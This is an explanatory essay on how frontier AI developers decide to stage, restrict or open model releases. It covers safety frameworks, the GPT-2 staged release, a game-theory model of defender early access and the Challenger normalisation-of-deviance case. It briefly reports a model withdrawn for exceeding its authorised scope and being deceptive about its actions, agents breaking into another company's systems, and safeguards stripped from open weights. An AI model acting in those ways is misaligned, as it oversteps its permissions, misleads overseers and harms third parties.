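# How decisions to stage or restrict the release of frontier AI models are made, and where safety commitments are weakened

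## What a release decision is, and how a safety commitment can be weakened

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A release decision is the choice made by the company that trains the model, its developer, about whether people outside the company may use it and, if so, who, when and within what limits. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the developer first evaluates the risk and, once it deems the risk acceptable, releases the system as a standalone model, an application or a service.

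Many developers make safety commitments before they face a release decision. These are stated promises about testing, safeguards, disclosure or stopping, meant to bind later decisions. Some developers have gathered these promises in a safety framework, a published document that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tabulates the frameworks of twelve developers. The promises are largely voluntary, and a developer that can rewrite its own promises may have weakened them by the time a valuable model is ready. Theories of organisation differ on where in the process this happens and why.

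### What the developer chooses

A release involves several choices, and a developer can be permissive on one and strict on another. The most obvious choice is when to release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a version of its flagship model, because the model did not stay within its authorised scope well enough; it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

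The developer also chooses the users. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them, to a few customers it had vetted. OpenAI said it would extend access to all approved customers of the same programme over the following weeks. This plan combined restricted access, which means giving a model or its riskiest functions only to selected users, with staged release, which means making a model available in steps, with time between them to learn.

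Users of the same model can get different functions and safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which a less capable model answers questions on some topics. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

A developer must also decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model without the developer. The Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a new model in the same week that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Unlike the other choices, publishing weights cannot be undone, because nobody can recall them, as *Beyond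 the Binary* (2026) points out. It adds that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by training the model further. CFG counts thousands of altered versions of open models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed.

Keeping a model in-house is also a choice, and not obviously the safe one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw the gap between AI power and human control widening. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff also debated whether future models should stay inside the companies altogether, and that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A developer's own staff and systems can use a model long before the public hears of it, and a promise that covers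 only public release does not apply to this internal deployment.

### The gradient from closed to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders these options into six levels of access, using systems publicised between 2018 and 2022. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, had earlier worked on release policy at OpenAI.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
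| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use a first version or part, with more to follow | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Put requests to the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes adapt it, while the developer can track use | GPT-3 |
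| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves, without every component, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Take everything, including data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Further down the table, outside researchers can audit and study more, and the developer can control less. Solaiman writes that keeping systems closed also has a drawback, because it concentrates power in the few companies able to build them. She also found that after GPT-2, developers more often closed or limited their language models, and that large companies' more powerful models tended to be at the closed end.

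A system's place on the gradient doesn't fully describe its release. In a staged release, the developer moves the system along the gradient over time, and the plan can fail midway. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Access at several of the levels can also be either gated (open to selected users) or public, though Solaiman warns that gating a download is unreliable because people who have the file can pass it on.

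With hosted or API access, the developer can still enforce use policies, monitor use, and revoke access after release, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which draws on Toby Shevlane's work on what he called structured access. These tools help only if the developer uses them. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a statement by eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, points out that a closed model without adequate monitoring would not provide the safety expected from closed release. Publishing a model's weights, in turn, does not mean that everyone can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers.

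### GPT-2 in 2019

The first well-known staged release was that of OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual weights, whose number is a rough measure of size). When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, it said it would not release the full version, and instead published a much smaller one and a technical paper. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

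Many specialists were sure that OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively and that some accused OpenAI of only wanting media attention. EFF, a digital-rights group, left open whether withholding the model was correct but criticised how OpenAI did it.

The February announcement promised a further public discussion in six months and no schedule of releases. The term "staged release" came in an update in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. The sizes then came out over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November, the date Synced (2019) gives for the final step. (OpenAI's early posts label the three smaller models 117, 345 and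 762 million.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained why the models were released in stages. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so they were more dangerous if misused, and findings from a small model could inform the decision on the next. The delay would also give researchers and the public time to adapt. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the models, some under legal agreements that took extensive negotiation.

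The findings were mixed. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI judged too low to rely on detection alone. There was no strong evidence of misuse, but this was only limited reassurance, because the monitoring largely covered public forums and OpenAI conceded that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe.

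OpenAI concluded that it could publish the full model, and that staged release and sharing with research partners were worth repeating. It also recommended better frameworks for weighing risks against benefits, and better communication between laboratories. By then, withholding the model offered less protection than it had in February. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other organisations had since released larger models. OpenAI still finished the staged release, partly to give later developers a complete test case.

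OpenAI never set a level of misuse or credibility that would have stopped the next release. In August it said only that a partner's findings or malicious use could change the plan. It also judged at least some of the releases by comparing the new model with the previous one. OpenAI became more inclined to release the largest model because its output was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter model. The gain over the 355-million-parameter model was more than four times as big.

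### Who decides what

Bateman and colleagues observed in 2024 that a small number of for-profit companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private.

Where the law allows, regulators can require disclosure, demand reasons, set conditions and punish breaches. Much of the new law works through disclosure. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, and the European Union's AI Act places transparency and safety duties on providers of general-purpose models. Some of the European rules require a company to state its reasons for going ahead with a deployment, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A government can also influence a release without a binding rule. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release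 over security concerns*, writes that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff the government would approve access customer by customer.

Deployers are the companies and public bodies that use another organisation's model, though Solaiman uses the word for whoever releases a system. A deployer decides whether to adopt a model, for which tasks and which people, and with what checks of its own. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists further measures available to a cloud company that offers someone else's model, including identity controls, rate limits, monitoring and staged access to capabilities. A deployer using a hosted model can add limits but can remove only those the developer allows it to, whereas a deployer with downloaded weights can remove the developer's safeguards.

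### Five ways to weaken a commitment

A commitment is weakened by any change that makes it less demanding, whether in its wording, interpretation, testing, exceptions or enforcement. Suppose a developer has promised: "Before we release a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks, outside experts will test its safeguards." This promise can weaken in each of these five ways.

- The text is changed: a new edition says that outside experts will test the safeguards "where practicable".
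- A term is reinterpreted: the company decides that "substantial help" means help to beginners only, so a model that mainly helps trained attackers needs no test.
- Testing is shortened: the experts had four weeks with the last model and get five days with this one.
- An exception is granted: one large customer receives the model before the tests are over, because its contract starts on Monday.
- A breach has no consequence: the company skips the tests, a newspaper finds out, and nobody inside or outside the company does anything about it.

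Only a change of text is easy for outsiders to spot, since anyone can compare two published editions. The other four can leave the text unchanged. To find them, outsiders would need to know how staff read a term, how long testers had, or who signed an exception, and little of this is public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist. It also cites a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were unevenly fulfilled. Counting edited documents will therefore probably miss much of the weakening.

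### Weakening or justified revision

A developer can justifiably remove a requirement from a safety commitment after learning that it was unnecessary. For example, dropping a test that has been shown never to detect anything makes the commitment less demanding without reducing protection. To outsiders, such a revision can look identical to one that weakens protection.

Outsiders usually lack the data to tell whether a change to a safeguard has weakened it, as a recent change to Anthropic's filters shows. In June 2026 the company said that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and would work to reduce false alarms. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) repeats Anthropic's own figure that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. If the new filters stop harmful requests as often as the old ones did, they have become more precise. To check this, an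 outsider would need the share of harmful requests that got through before and after the change, but the 55% figure covers only legitimate requests.

To judge whether a developer revised a commitment because of new evidence, one would have to know what the evidence was, whether the developer had it before making the change, and whether it concerned the risk that the commitment addressed. A lost contract is new information, but not about that risk. The judgment is much easier if the developer said beforehand what would change its mind. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends that a release memorandum define what would reopen the decision. Consistency is another test, because a developer that relaxes its rules after good news but never tightens them after bad news is not revising them on the evidence. Bateman and colleagues ask developers to apply their judgments consistently and explain them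 openly.

Competition makes the distinction hard to draw even when the records are complete. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, one more release may add little risk, and Bateman and colleagues argue that release decisions should depend on this marginal risk. But a company that wants to sell its model can also use the rival's release as a convenient excuse. If the records don't show which reason led to the decision, we can conclude only that the commitment now demands less and that the justification is unproven.

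### Two rival explanations

Developers say they make release decisions by applying written thresholds to evidence, and that review bodies check the result. There are two other explanations for these decisions.

On the incremental view, release practice develops through many small steps, and people judge each step against the previous one. A commitment can then lose much of its force without anyone deciding to weaken it.

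On the bargaining view, the terms of a release are a settlement between parties with different interests and powers, such as executives, safety staff, investors, governments and large customers. A commitment is then weakened where the people who want to keep it have the least power to insist on it.

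## The developers' account of release as the application of a written rule

OpenAI is the strongest case for the rule account, the developers' explanation that they make release decisions by applying a written rule. The company's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and it gives a detailed procedure for applying them. OpenAI has followed the framework even when doing so was somewhat to its disadvantage.

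### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. The company still used the April 2025 thresholds to rate a new model in late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

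OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model could contribute to harm on this scale, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention |
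| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Does AI research better than any human scientist, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

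Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might get around the released model's refusals. For each test, it sets in advance the score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

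The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to elicit dangerous behaviour. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than on the scores alone.

Before OpenAI deploys a model that has reached High, it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text doesn't specify which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, and it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has worked that out.

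For each deployment that needs safeguards, staff list the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, and assess the remaining risk. They can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The advisory group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient.

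The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### Who has the last word

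The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

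By November 2026 OpenAI had added safety reviews at earlier points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before employees can use a research model and another before outsiders can. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team, the staff behind these reviews, in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

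Anthropic and Google DeepMind assigned the final release decision differently in their 2025 frameworks, which both have since revised. At Anthropic, the chief executive decided together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. If they chose to go ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind's framework named no individual and required an "appropriate corporate governance body" to find the written safety case adequate before a model that had reached one of the framework's thresholds could become generally available.

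All three arrangements leave the decision inside the company. A defender of the rule account can accept this, because someone has to apply any rule. But the account depends on whether leaders follow the recommendations they get, and outsiders can't easily check this at OpenAI. The company promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but not the advisory group's recommendation, so nobody outside can count how often leadership has overruled the group.

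### The company as a single rational chooser

The rule account treats a company as if it were a single decision-maker. The political scientist Graham Allison described this way of explaining decisions in a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis and in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). In his first model, the rational-actor model, a government considers its options, estimates the consequences of each, and picks the one that best serves its goals. An analyst explains the government's action by looking for the goal that made it sensible.

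Allison saw that a clever analyst can find a goal that makes almost any action look rational. Written thresholds help because, if a company states its goal and its test before it has the model, nobody has to guess them afterwards.

But thresholds don't fully determine how a model is released. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical in cybersecurity. It released Terra, with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra, to developers and all users of several paid plans, but gave GPT-6 Cyber only to a few vetted customers. Both releases can comply with the framework, which accepts strong refusals and monitoring as well as trusted access. The Critical rating therefore explains why each model needed safeguards but not why access differed. To decide who gets access rationally, a developer also needs some way of comparing forms of release.

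### Early access as the best move in a game

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for cybersecurity with a mathematical model. The players are a laboratory with a new AI model, a defender who patches software, and an adversary who attacks it. The laboratory first commits to a release policy and the other two then respond, an arrangement game theorists call a Stackelberg game. The laboratory chooses the number of weekly rounds, $W$, during which only the defender has the new AI model. If $W$ is zero, the release is public from the start. The laboratory can also withhold the AI model from both sides for all 48 rounds of the game.

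The defender and the adversary then race each other over the same software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The adversary must find the flaw and build an exploit, a working method of attack. Once a patch is out, the adversary can instead identify the flaw by taking the patch apart. Each player attempts one step per round, and the chance of success depends on which AI model that player has. An adversary with a working exploit can do damage in every remaining round, though less as more users install the patch.

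The laboratory's payoff from a public release or a period of early access is

$$U_{\text{lab}}(W) = u_{\text{def}}(W) - c \cdot W$$

Here $u_{\text{def}}$ is the defender's welfare, which falls with the damage suffered and the cost of the defender's own work, and $c$ is the laboratory's cost per week of delay. A laboratory that withholds the model altogether bears this cost for all 48 rounds. The calculation solves the race for every possible policy and selects the one with the highest payoff.

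Only part of this model is based on measurements. Software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known vulnerability, so in the model a patch reaches every user nine weeks after it ships. No one has measured the success rates, so Landolt and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to estimate the chance that a weekly attempt succeeds, both for Claude Opus 4.6 and for its more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview. They had GPT-5.1 play five security professionals, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, gave each the same benchmark results and developers' documentation, and averaged their estimates.

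| Step | Player | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | Adversary | 14% | 26% |
| Turn a shipped patch into an exploit | Adversary | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | Defender | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | Defender | 29% | 37% |

A rough calculation from the table shows why early access helps. It takes the average wait for each step as one divided by the step's success rate, allows one week for shipping, and ignores exploits made from patches. If both sides have Opus 4.6, the adversary has an exploit after about 11.7 weeks and the defender ships a patch after 13.2. If both have Mythos, the times fall to 7.1 and 10.2 weeks, which leaves the defender further behind. If only the defender has Mythos, the patch ships at 10.2 weeks, before the exploit is ready at 11.7.

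The full model shows the same result. When both sides upgraded from GPT-4o to Mythos, attacks became more frequent and the defender's welfare hardly changed. A gap between the two sides helped the defender much more than better models for both.

Landolt and colleagues report results from two set-ups for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. In the first, with two software flaws and the panel's average success rates, the best policy was 24 rounds of early access (about 168 days), which lowered the attack frequency from 0.34 under public release to 0.27. In the second, with one flaw, they varied the success rates at random within the panel's range of disagreement. Early access was the best choice in 95% of 150 draws, for a median of 12 rounds (84 days), and the best period was between 9 and 15 rounds in the middle 80% of draws.

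The 95% figure measures how much the result depends on disagreement among five personas played by one language model, and these personas could easily all be wrong in the same direction. It is also calculated for a fixed cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues could not find this cost in public data, so they chose a value from the range in which the length of early access is a real trade-off. Early access stayed optimal across the costs they examined for this step, but its best length changed. They describe the conversion into days as approximate. The finding that defenders should get access first is therefore much better supported than any specific number of weeks for that early access.

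The equation also assumes that the laboratory counts the defender's losses fully as its own. Landolt and colleagues concede that a real laboratory might choose a shorter period than is best for society, and they leave competition between laboratories to future work. Their model also assumes that early access cannot leak to the adversary. Anthropic did give selected partners Mythos Preview first, which matches the model, but the paper came out afterwards, so the match is weak evidence that Anthropic reasoned this way. The model does show that restricting a release can be the rational choice for a laboratory that cares enough about other people's security.

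### What the account predicts

If the rule account is right, a developer will restrict a model and tighten its safeguards when tests show that the model has crossed a threshold or may have done so. Two models with the same rating will have to meet the same standard of protection, regardless of how much money each might make. Commitments will change when the evidence about a risk changes, whether the new evidence suggests the risk is higher or lower.

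Some of OpenAI's conduct fits. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that in June 2025 the company strengthened safeguards and expanded testing as its models approached High in biology. It did something similar in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and paused internal work on the model that fell short of stricter security requirements. (More testing led to the Critical rating in September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.)

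These measures were expensive. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards, and the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Such expense would be odd if OpenAI only wanted its framework for show. Still, OpenAI had strong reasons to tighten security with or without a framework, because its agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

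The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this account less well. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems gave a second reason besides the model's tendency to exceed its authorised scope: it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. The decision was based on test results, but these showed a problem with the model's behaviour, not a newly crossed capability threshold. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company without a safety framework might have withdrawn it for the same reason.

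### How much risk is acceptable

The rule is least definite at its most important step, deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, organisations that follow established risk management set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compare the measured risk with them. A safety goal can be as definite as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The paper finds that frontier AI safety practices often fit badly with this approach and may even undermine it.

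OpenAI's criterion is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm but doesn't give a probability of it that would be too high. The framework has staff set a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard but doesn't publish those standards. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the text wasn't much of a commitment because it generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

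*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. This matters for a procedure like OpenAI's, which matches safeguards to a list of plausible routes to harm. If nobody thinks of a route, it gets no safeguard of its own, and the estimate of remaining risk leaves it out.

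A defender can reply that a precise limit would suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. The same paper points to a lack of stable scientific consensus, and the fictional experts in *The Oracle's Gambit* illustrate how uncertain the available numbers can be. On this view, developers should err on the side of caution. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that judgment.

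The written rule works well for capability, where uncertainty leads to a stricter rating, but less well for safeguards. The company still decides when safeguards are sufficient, and if it never says what would be insufficient, almost any release can comply. The prediction that restrictions follow thresholds then becomes hard to refute, which is the weakness Allison saw in rational-actor explanations generally.

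Outside scrutiny could help. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal models, code, data and staff. The four firms will study whether models covertly work against their developers, how well monitoring works, and what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss. The tasks ITPro lists do not include judging whether the remaining risk was low enough to release a model. The agreements also give only ambiguous support to the claim that commitments follow evidence, because they came after incidents that revealed real failures, but also after California had sued OpenAI and the company had promised independent assessments in an accord with the White House.

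Defenders can also blame competition for some of the vagueness, since a company that binds itself to a strict limit may lose ground to rivals that don't. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a shared rule requiring every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They argue that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. That would make a strict rule easier to follow, but the developers would still have to agree on what "sufficient" means.

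## The incremental view and how small steps shift a standard

When a written rule doesn't specify how much risk is too much, the people applying it need something else to compare a new model with, and the last model they released is the obvious choice. On the incremental view, release practice generally develops through a series of these comparisons, without anyone deciding on the overall change.

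Scholars of public policy and management first described small steps as a sensible way to act when nobody can foresee the consequences. Developers make a similar case for releasing models gradually. Researchers who study accidents found that small steps can also lead an organisation into danger without anyone inside noticing.

### Muddling through

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of the incremental view in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), which contrasts a "root" and a "branch" method of making policy. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* compares the two for students. Under the root method, an official settles the objectives first, examines every important option and consequence, and picks the policy that best serves the objectives. Under the branch method, the official compares a few options, works out the objectives along the way, and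 ignores many possible outcomes. A policy is good under this method if people can agree on it, even if they want it for different reasons.

Lindblom thought that officials use the branch method because the root method is beyond anyone's capacity. *Decisionmaking in Taxation and Expenditures* (Lindblom, 1961) gives the example of the American federal budget, which ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings. Nobody could make all the comparisons that a full review would need. Lindblom also compared officials to shoppers. Someone buying a car finds out how much speed is worth relative to status by comparing actual cars, rather than deciding beforehand. Similarly, an AI developer may be able to decide how much risk of cyberattack is acceptable only when it considers a particular model with particular safeguards.

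The 1959 essay gives reasons why small steps are safer than large ones. Officials know roughly what a step will do because they have taken similar ones before, and they don't have to predict the results of a big jump. They can check their predictions as they go and can often correct a mistake fairly quickly.

Lindblom acknowledged that people using this method neglect important consequences, but argued that somebody else would attend to them. In his example, a president plans new highways to serve defence and traffic, and ignores the toll roads that will lose money. The toll road operators then object in Congress. (Such adjustment between groups includes bargaining, so his theory overlaps with the rival view.) His argument is weaker for AI releases, because developers make most of these decisions in private and the people who would object may not hear of them in time.

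Yehezkel Dror, an early critic, replied in 1964 that small steps work only if present policy is already fairly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it changes much. Frontier AI does not fit these conditions well, since each new model changes both. More recently, Bendor found in *Incrementalism* that Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning has held up well, but that the alternative Lindblom proposed has a more mixed record.

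### Strategies that nobody planned

James Brian Quinn, a management scholar, studied how ten large corporations changed their strategies and found executives who moved in small steps on purpose. He called this "logical incrementalism" in a 1978 article and a 1980 book. The executives started with a rough goal and worked out the details as they went. Quinn argues in *Managing Strategic Change* that small steps gave them better information, let them learn from outside reactions, and kept them from committing too early. Small steps also helped them deal with political resistance inside the company, another way in which incrementalism overlaps with bargaining.

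Quinn (1982), in *Managing strategies incrementally*, describes companies that used refined pieces of formal analysis within a process that was otherwise fragmented and intuitive. A developer's threshold tests could play a similarly limited role, assessing a model's capabilities rigorously but leaving most decisions about the release to be made in other ways.

Quinn's executives may not have worked the way they described, however. Johnson, in *Managing change*, warns that managers who espouse logical incrementalism don't necessarily practise it. The same doubt applies to a developer that describes its releases as a careful series of experiments. To show that it is learning, the developer would have to point to releases it changed because of what it found in earlier ones.

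Henry Mintzberg and James Waters went further in "Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent" (1985). They defined a strategy as a pattern in a stream of actions, so an organisation can have one it never intended. A strategy is perfectly deliberate if the organisation had precise intentions, everyone shared them, and events turned out exactly as intended. It is perfectly emergent if the actions form a consistent pattern that nobody intended. Most real strategies fall in between. For example, in what they called an umbrella strategy, leaders set broad limits and others decide what to do within them.

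A safety framework that requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk, as OpenAI's does, resembles an umbrella strategy, because the leaders chose the phrase deliberately but its practical meaning develops with each release. Anyone who wants to know the current standard would have to look at the series of releases as well as the framework.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's argument for what it calls iterative deployment is close to Lindblom's. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adapt, and that developers learn to handle new problems through a tight loop of feedback and correction. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) described OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2 as outsized caution. OpenAI wrote that such caution made sense if very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump, but it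 now expected a series of gradually more useful systems and wanted to learn from each.

The argument for incremental release is reasonable, because laboratory tests can't reproduce everything that millions of users will try, and a developer that waits for certainty will learn little about how people use its models. But the developer can apply what it learns from one release to the next only if problems become visible before then. Some misuse is hard to observe, as OpenAI found with GPT-2, so a year without reported misuse may mean only that nobody noticed it.

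Lindblom's official could also undo a mistake. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw access but can't undo the harm already done, and one that has published the weights can't withdraw access either. A small step in capability may also have a large effect. If an automated attack needs ten successful stages in a row, raising the success rate at each stage from 80% to 90% increases the chance of completing the attack from about 11% to 35%.

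### The Challenger launch decision

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept departures from a safety norm as normal because nothing has gone wrong. She developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The rings were supposed to stay intact, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, studied the damage and concluded that the ring still had a margin of safety and a second ring behind it. More damage followed on later flights, and the engineers came to treat a certain amount of erosion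 as an acceptable risk.

In 1985 engineers found that gas had burned through a first ring and damaged its backup. NASA formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction for each flight. The engineers ran tests, did calculations, and presented the results at formal reviews, so none of this was secret or careless.

The night before the last launch was exceptionally cold. In Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy*, Thiokol manager Allan McDonald recalls hearing that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) and worrying that the O-rings would not work. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, 34 people in three places joined the teleconference that followed. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest earlier launch, when gas had leaked badly past a ring. NASA managers objected that gas had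 also leaked on a flight at 75°F.

Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they came back on the line, the company recommended the launch.

To many people this looked like plain managerial pressure. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan at first thought so too. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the commission's report suggested "amoral, calculating managers". *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, by Vaughan, describes this standard model of corporate misconduct, in which a firm breaks a rule when it expects to gain more from the violation than it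 will lose.

After working through the records, Vaughan changed her mind and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. The managers had followed NASA's procedures, including in granting the waivers that outsiders later took for violations. They had postponed launches before, and an accident would harm NASA far more than another delay, so a calculating manager who believed the warning would have waited.

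In her account, the managers found the engineers' warning weak because they judged it by a standard that years of successful flights had shifted. The engineers' argument from temperature rested on flights where the rings had been damaged. The commission later compared all the flights, including those without damage. Three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above showed heat damage to the rings, as did all four at 63°F or below. NASA's own data contained this pattern, but nobody presented it that night.

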